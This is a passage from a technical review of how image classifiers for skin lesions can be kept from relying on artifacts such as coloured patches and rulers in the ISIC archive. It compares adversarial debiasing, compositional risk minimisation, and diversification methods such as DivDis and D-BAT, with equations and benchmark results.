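| Inception-v4 | Background normalised | 0.558 ± 0.024 | 0.724 ± 0.012 | not tested |
| ResNet-152 | LNTL | 0.545 ± 0.030 | 0.784 ± 0.008 | 0.701 ± 0.011 |

LNTL raised the ResNet-18's AUC on the trap test by 0.067 to 0.514, which is still close to chance. Background normalisation did better than LNTL on the trap test but worse on the Atlas. It also lowered the Inception-v4's AUC on ordinary ISIC images from 0.863 to 0.815. Like NoiseCrop, it cannot remove anything that lies across the lesion.

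Bissoto and colleagues considered the gain on clinical photographs the most promising result. But the largest difference, from 0.634 to 0.701, is between two different networks. For the ResNet-18, the gain was 0.024, about the size of the standard deviation. They also tried training on the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, attaching the adversaries at other depths, and giving the adversaries more layers, but none of these changes improved the results. They concluded that methods of this kind were not ready for skin lesions.

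Their results provide almost no evidence about the coloured patches. According to the workshop slides of Bissoto and colleagues, the correlation between patches and malignancy was −0.11 in the trap training set and −0.16 in the test set, so the trap did not reverse it. The Atlas has no patches.

Kumar and colleagues later tested a similar method, domain-adversarial training, on ISIC images with some patches pasted onto malignant lesions. The trained model correctly classified 73.0% of the malignant test images with pasted patches, far more than ERM but slightly fewer than Group DRO. The adversary could still recognise patches in benign images, so the features had not become independent of the patch. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the diagnostic layers relied on the patch too strongly for the adversary to counteract.

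They then trained the diagnostic layers with Group DRO, kept the adversary, and fine-tuned the classifier on a small balanced set. This made the artifacts harder for the adversary to predict and raised accuracy on the same group to 81.3%. Group DRO with its correction for small groups reached 80.3% without an adversary, and the difference between the two results is well within the standard deviations.

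### Hiding the patch also hides the diagnosis

There is a more basic reason to expect trouble when a group is empty. If the features reveal nothing about the patch, any classifier that uses them must call the same share of images malignant with and without patches. Let s be its sensitivity, F₀ its false positive rate on benign lesions without a patch, and F₁ the rate on benign lesions with one. In the ISIC counts, this requires

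F₁ = 0.195 · s + 0.805 · F₀

A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on patch-free lesions would have to label about 26% of the benign lesions with patches as malignant. A perfect classifier is impossible under this rule because its "malignant" predictions would reveal that the image has no patch, and the adversary would use that information.

The problem is worse if the classifier treats benign lesions the same with or without a patch, as researchers want. Setting F₁ equal to F₀ in the equation gives F₀ = s. The classifier then labels benign lesions malignant as often as it does malignant ones, so it is no better than guessing. A classifier that completely defeats the adversary therefore cannot both ignore the patch and be useful. A smaller λ allows a compromise, but the features then still contain some information about the patch.

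The same conflict probably contributed to LNTL's poor results. The trap training set strengthened the correlation between artifacts and diagnosis (0.41 for rulers), so removing all ruler information from the features would also have removed some information about the diagnosis.

Training the adversary only on benign images would remove the conflict. The features would then have to be the same for benign lesions with and without patches, while the features of malignant lesions could still differ. Like the direction h, this version needs both benign groups, so it would not work on a fully confounded dataset. It also would not determine how a melanoma's features change when a patch appears. None of the experiments above used this version.

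### What else the direction contains

Comparing only benign images keeps the diagnosis out of h, but not the other differences between SONIC and the rest of the archive. Besides the patch, the two groups differ in patient age, lesion scale and camera. The difference of their averages includes all of these, because it cancels only noise unrelated to the patch label. An adversary trained on benign images would have the same problem.

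Removing the camera and scale signals along with the patch signal may help. Removing the age signal is more doubtful, because the globular pattern of children's moles has some medical connection with the diagnosis. A researcher who projects out h cannot tell from the ISIC labels which of these signals the network has lost.

Two cases from Anders and colleagues show how removing an artifact signal can affect other features. In a set of photographs of stoles, the images with rounded corners all showed the same person wearing the same blue stole. Projection at a late layer mainly reduced the network's attention to the stole, while increasing its attention to the corners. In portraits, they estimated a direction for shirt collars from images of men with and without collars. The direction also captured visible ears, which often appear with collars.

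In the portraits, applying the collar direction to images of women did not reliably reduce the network's use of the collar, and in one example increased that use. A direction estimated within one class may therefore fail in the other. This is a second concern for ISIC, where the patch direction can be estimated only from benign images but the correction has to work on melanomas.

Edited images could address both concerns. Dreyer and colleagues and Pahde and colleagues computed a reference direction by inserting an artifact into an image and subtracting the original activations:

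Δa(x) = a(x with artifact) − a(x)

They used it to check their estimates and corrected networks, but the average of Δa over many lesions could also serve as h. The patient, scale and camera stay the same within each pair, and the images can include melanomas. However, the estimate depends on how realistic the pasted patches are and requires the masks that ClArC was meant to avoid. A researcher who has melanoma images with pasted patches could also add them to the training set.

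## Assumptions that allow prediction for an unseen combination

Researchers without edited images, masks or an artifact direction can make predictions for melanomas beside patches only if they assume that something learned from the existing images also holds for those melanomas. They might assume that diagnosis and patch affect an image separately, so that the other three groups determine the fourth. Or they might train several classifiers that fit the data equally well and use new, unlabelled images to find where the classifiers' predictions differ. The papers that introduced these methods report no test on the ISIC patches, but the archive's counts and history give some idea of how well the methods would work there.

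### The fourth group as a sum of the other three

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, start from the log-density of an image, the logarithm of how likely the image is within its group. They assume that it is a sum with a separate term for each attribute:

log p(x | y, a) = −E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a) − log Z(y, a)

Here x is the image, y the diagnosis and a the patch status. E₁ is low when the image fits the diagnosis, and E₂ is low when it fits the patch status. Z is a constant for each group that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three ISIC groups that have images, this gives

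log p(x | malignant, none) = −E₁(x, malignant) − E₂(x, none) − constant

log p(x | benign, patch) = −E₁(x, benign) − E₂(x, patch) − constant

log p(x | benign, none) = −E₁(x, benign) − E₂(x, none) − constant

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third cancels E₁(x, benign) and E₂(x, none). What remains is −E₁(x, malignant) − E₂(x, patch), the two terms of the missing group, so

log p(x | malignant, patch) = log p(x | malignant, none) + log p(x | benign, patch) − log p(x | benign, none) + constant

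The constant is the same for every image, and it follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1.

If we move log p(x | benign, patch) to the left-hand side, the assumption becomes that an image gives the same evidence for "malignant" over "benign" with a patch as without one, apart from a fixed shift. This is plausible for a sticker. The three-number model, z = w·s + v·a + b, has the same form, with v as the shift.

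The rule extends to several artifacts. With the seven artifacts that Bissoto and colleagues annotated, nine suitable groups would be enough to calculate all 256 combinations of diagnosis and artifacts: benign lesions without artifacts, malignant lesions without artifacts, and benign lesions with each artifact alone. A fully confounded dataset has only two groups, which are too few to calculate the others. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the additive assumption alone does not allow prediction for any group that cannot be calculated from such sums.

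### From the sum to a classifier

Estimating the density of whole images is very difficult, so compositional risk minimisation (CRM) trains a classifier instead:

1. Train a network to predict diagnosis and patch status together, choosing among the three groups that have images. A group's score is −E₁ − E₂, plus the logarithm of its training share r, minus a learned bias B.
2. Replace the training shares with the shares expected in future. By default, all four groups get a quarter.
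3. Calculate new biases B*, including one for the missing group.
4. For a new image, turn the four scores into probabilities and add up the two malignant ones.

The new bias is an average over the training images:

B*(y, a) = log meanₓ [ exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) / Σ_g exp(−E₁(x, y_g) − E₂(x, a_g) + log r_g − B_g) ]

where g runs over the three groups with images.

Predicting the patch as well as the diagnosis removes most of the pressure to use the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Leave out shares and biases, and suppose that a child's mole beside a patch has a diagnosis score of −2 (malignant relative to benign) and a patch score of 10. In ordinary training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the diagnosis score is the predicted probability of malignancy, 0.12. In CRM it is the probability of the group "malignant without patch":

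e^(−2) / (1 + e^10 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.000006

The patch score already explains the image, so lowering the diagnosis score further barely helps. But no training image shows how the diagnosis score should respond to a patch beside a melanoma.

The theory avoids this gap by assuming that every image could in principle occur in every group. But an image with a bright patch cannot occur in a patch-free group, so for such an image the formula above subtracts the logarithm of zero from the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The network still returns finite scores, but experiments are needed to test how good they are.

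The default shares are also an assumption. Giving each group a quarter share means half of all lesions beside patches are malignant. Researchers have to choose this rate themselves, as they do with pasted images.

### Experiments with whole groups left out

Mahajan and colleagues took benchmarks with images in every group and removed one group at a time from the training and validation sets but kept it in the test set, so they could measure accuracy on real images of the missing combination. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for the image datasets and repeated each run with three random seeds. Logit correction, one of the methods they compared, shifts a network's scores according to how common each group is. The table gives worst-group accuracies (%) for three of the removed groups.

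| Training | Waterbirds, no waterbirds on land | CelebA, no blond men | CelebA, no blond women |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 38.3 | 27.7 | 4.0 |
| Group DRO | 67.0 | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| Logit correction | 79.0 | 55.3 | 21.0 |
| CRM | 83.7 | 88.0 | 73.3 |

The case without blond men is the closest to ISIC, because the missing group belongs to the rarer class. CRM came within a percentage point of the 89.0% it reached when the training data included blond men, while Group DRO fell from 91.0% to 51.7%. CRM's average accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 96.0% for ERM, partly because equal shares overstate how common blond hair is.

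CRM's advantage varied by dataset. Averaged over all four choices of removed group, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.7%, only slightly above the 77.3% of another method that adjusts scores. On CelebA it led the next best method by 14 points, and by 28.9 points in a version with five attributes. Using the biases from training instead of calculating new ones lowered CRM's average worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA.

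### Children's moles and the additive assumption

CRM's guarantee requires the images of a group to look alike in training and testing, as they do in these benchmarks. ISIC would probably violate this requirement, because a clinic that used patches to monitor suspicious lesions would mostly photograph adults, not children like those in SONIC. The term log p(x | benign, patch) − log p(x | benign, none) therefore describes the sticker together with everything else that sets the SONIC images apart.

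A small example shows the likely error. Suppose a score s measures how suspicious a lesion looks and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Its mean is 0 for benign lesions without a patch, 2 for malignant lesions without one, and −1 for the children's moles. The additive formula then gives malignant lesions with patches a mean of 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. If both diagnoses are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between their means, at s = 1 without a patch and s = 0 with one.

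That lower threshold would suit children whose melanomas looked milder in the same way as their moles. In a clinic for adults, where a patch changes nothing about the lesion, the means would still be 0 and 2. The classifier would then detect 98% of melanomas beside patches but falsely flag half of the moles beside them, compared with 84% and 16% at the correct threshold. Relying on the additive assumption could therefore reduce missed cancers but lead to more unnecessary biopsies.

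SONIC itself may offer a way to separate the sticker from the children. If the couple of hundred SONIC images that seem to have no patch really lack one, researchers could treat the source as a third attribute:

log p(x | malignant, other source, patch) = log p(x | malignant, other source, none) + log p(x | benign, SONIC, patch) − log p(x | benign, SONIC, none) + constant

The last two density terms both come from SONIC, so the effects of age, scale and camera would largely cancel. Someone would first have to check these images for patches that the masking program may have missed.

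### Classifiers that disagree

Another approach accepts that the training data fit more than one classifier and tries to learn several of them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a classifier. All heads must fit the labelled images, but their predictions on a second, unlabelled set should be as independent of each other as possible:

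L = Σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head fᵢ on the labelled images. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is zero when one prediction reveals nothing about the other:

I(fᵢ; fⱼ) = Σ p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) · log [ p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) / (p(ŷᵢ) · p(ŷⱼ)) ]

The last term keeps each head's share of "malignant" predictions close to an expected share p(y), so a head cannot give every unlabelled image the same label. Lee and colleagues chose independence instead of maximum disagreement because a head that always predicts the opposite of another still uses the same feature.

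Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do reward disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first network as usual. It then trains a second one on the same labels with an added penalty for every unlabelled image on which the two agree:

A = −log( p₁(benign) · p₂(malignant) + p₁(malignant) · p₂(benign) )

If both networks give a probability of malignancy of 0.95, the penalty is 2.35. If the second gives 0.05 instead, it is 0.10.

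Both methods depend on what the unlabelled images show. In the fully confounded ruler example, a perfect melanoma detector and a perfect ruler detector fit the labels equally well. The table shows how these two detectors would score on different unlabelled sets with equal numbers of melanomas and moles.

| Unlabelled images | Mutual information | Images on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two training combinations | 0.69 | 0% |
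| All four combinations equally | 0 | 50% |
| Only the two missing combinations | 0.69 | 100% |

Two copies of the ruler detector would score 0.69 and 0% in every row. In the first row, neither method favours learning the melanoma detector. DivDis works best in the second row and D-BAT in the third, where the DivDis penalty is as high for the useful pair as for two identical detectors. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports consistent results. The performance of both methods depended strongly on how often the shortcut held in the unlabelled images, and neither was best in every case.

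### Results with a perfect shortcut

Lee and colleagues removed both small groups from the training data of Waterbirds and of four CelebA tasks. DivDis trained two heads and used 16 labels to choose between them. Its unlabelled images came from the original validation sets, which contain the missing combinations. Waterbirds suits DivDis especially well because its validation set is balanced. The table gives worst-group accuracies (%), where guessing would give 50.

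| Task (shortcut) | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Mouth slightly open (lipstick) | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Labelled "attractive" (smile) | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Heavy makeup (big lips) | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |

ERM and Group DRO had neither the unlabelled images nor the 16 labels, which accounts for much of the difference. In a fairer comparison, DFR and ERM also received labelled images from the same target data, and DivDis with 4 labels beat both methods when they had 128. On wavy hair, DivDis did worse than ERM. The ERM network probably relied mostly on hair already, so making the heads disagree could add little.

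Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on pictures that combine a handwritten digit with a car or a truck. In training, each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. This resembles the test in which Kirichenko and colleagues could not reliably recover the harder feature. An ordinary network recognised the vehicle with 50.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, and D-BAT raised this to 73.3%. When the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, D-BAT reached only 58.0%. Unlabelled images of patches beside other skin conditions might therefore help much less than images of patches beside moles and melanomas.

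The chest drain is the only medical shortcut in these tests that resembles the ISIC patches. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on CXR-14 with unlabelled X-rays, half of which showed a drain. The AUC for pneumothorax without a drain rose from 0.717 to 0.737, while the AUC with a drain stayed at about 0.90. The gain is well above the standard deviations, but most of the gap between the two groups remains. The group without a drain was also not empty, and building the unlabelled set required knowing which X-rays showed a drain.

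### Disagreement on ISIC

ISIC leaves less room for heads to disagree than a fully confounded dataset does, because every head has to classify patch-free lesions correctly and the children's moles as benign. A head that does not use patches and one that classifies every lesion beside a patch as benign would differ only on melanomas beside patches. The unlabelled images would therefore have to come from a clinic that uses similar stickers. Pasting patches into melanoma images would also produce this combination, but the labels of those images are known, so researchers could train on them directly.

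If such a clinic puts patches beside half of its lesions and 11.5% of lesions are malignant, as in ISIC, about 6% of its images would show melanomas beside patches. The heads could also reduce the penalty by disagreeing about ambiguous lesions that have no patch. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which the second network may learn to tell the unlabelled images from the training images if that is easier than learning a new feature. In ISIC, a network could recognise the new clinic by its camera and change its predictions only for that clinic's images.

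Choosing between the heads would be cheap with the right labels. Lee and colleagues prove that a random sample of

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels is enough to find the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best two. For two heads that differ on 6% of images, 95% confidence would require about 2,400 labels. Labelling the images on which the heads disagree most is far more efficient, and in one of their tests a single such label was enough. In the clinic, these images would mostly show melanomas beside patches, if the heads had learned the intended difference. Biopsy results for a handful of them would settle the choice, and would also give researchers their first real images of the missing group.

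### Benchmarks with missing groups

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, none of them dermoscopic. In three of the datasets, an attribute is absent from training but present in testing, a problem they call "attribute generalization". Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those with classes of unequal size. When attributes were absent from training, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points.

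Two of the three datasets test new backgrounds or new subtypes of a class, which is a different problem from a missing combination of familiar attributes. The third, NICO++, is closer to ISIC. It has 60 classes of objects in 6 settings, and 23 of the 360 combinations have no training images. Worst-group accuracy was 35.0% for ERM, 31.1% for Group DRO and 38.0% for DFR, with standard deviations of up to about 4 points. In later experiments by Mahajan and colleagues, CRM reached 40.3% and ERM 35.3%, but CRM's standard error was 4.3 points. Several methods in both studies scored exactly 25% or about 33% in every run, so the worst group probably has only a few test images. That group may also have had training images, so the NICO++ results are weak evidence of how well any method handles an empty group.

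Recent research on missing combinations mostly uses everyday images. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports tests of more than 5,000 vision models on new combinations of known concepts. It also introduces the Attribute Invariant Network, which adds few parameters and handled such combinations significantly better than standard designs. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) includes completely absent groups in its problem definition. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a proof that Group DRO can do worse than ERM on a group left out of its objective, although the omitted groups in that paper are present but unlabelled.

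*Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Liu, Li and Niu, November 2026) applied a rule much like the additive formula to features from a model of images and text. To recognise a combination absent from training, the method takes the change an attribute causes in one object's features and adds it to another's. It outperformed strong earlier methods on three standard benchmarks. The equivalent for ISIC would add the difference in features between moles with and without patches to the features of a melanoma, much as A-ClArC does.
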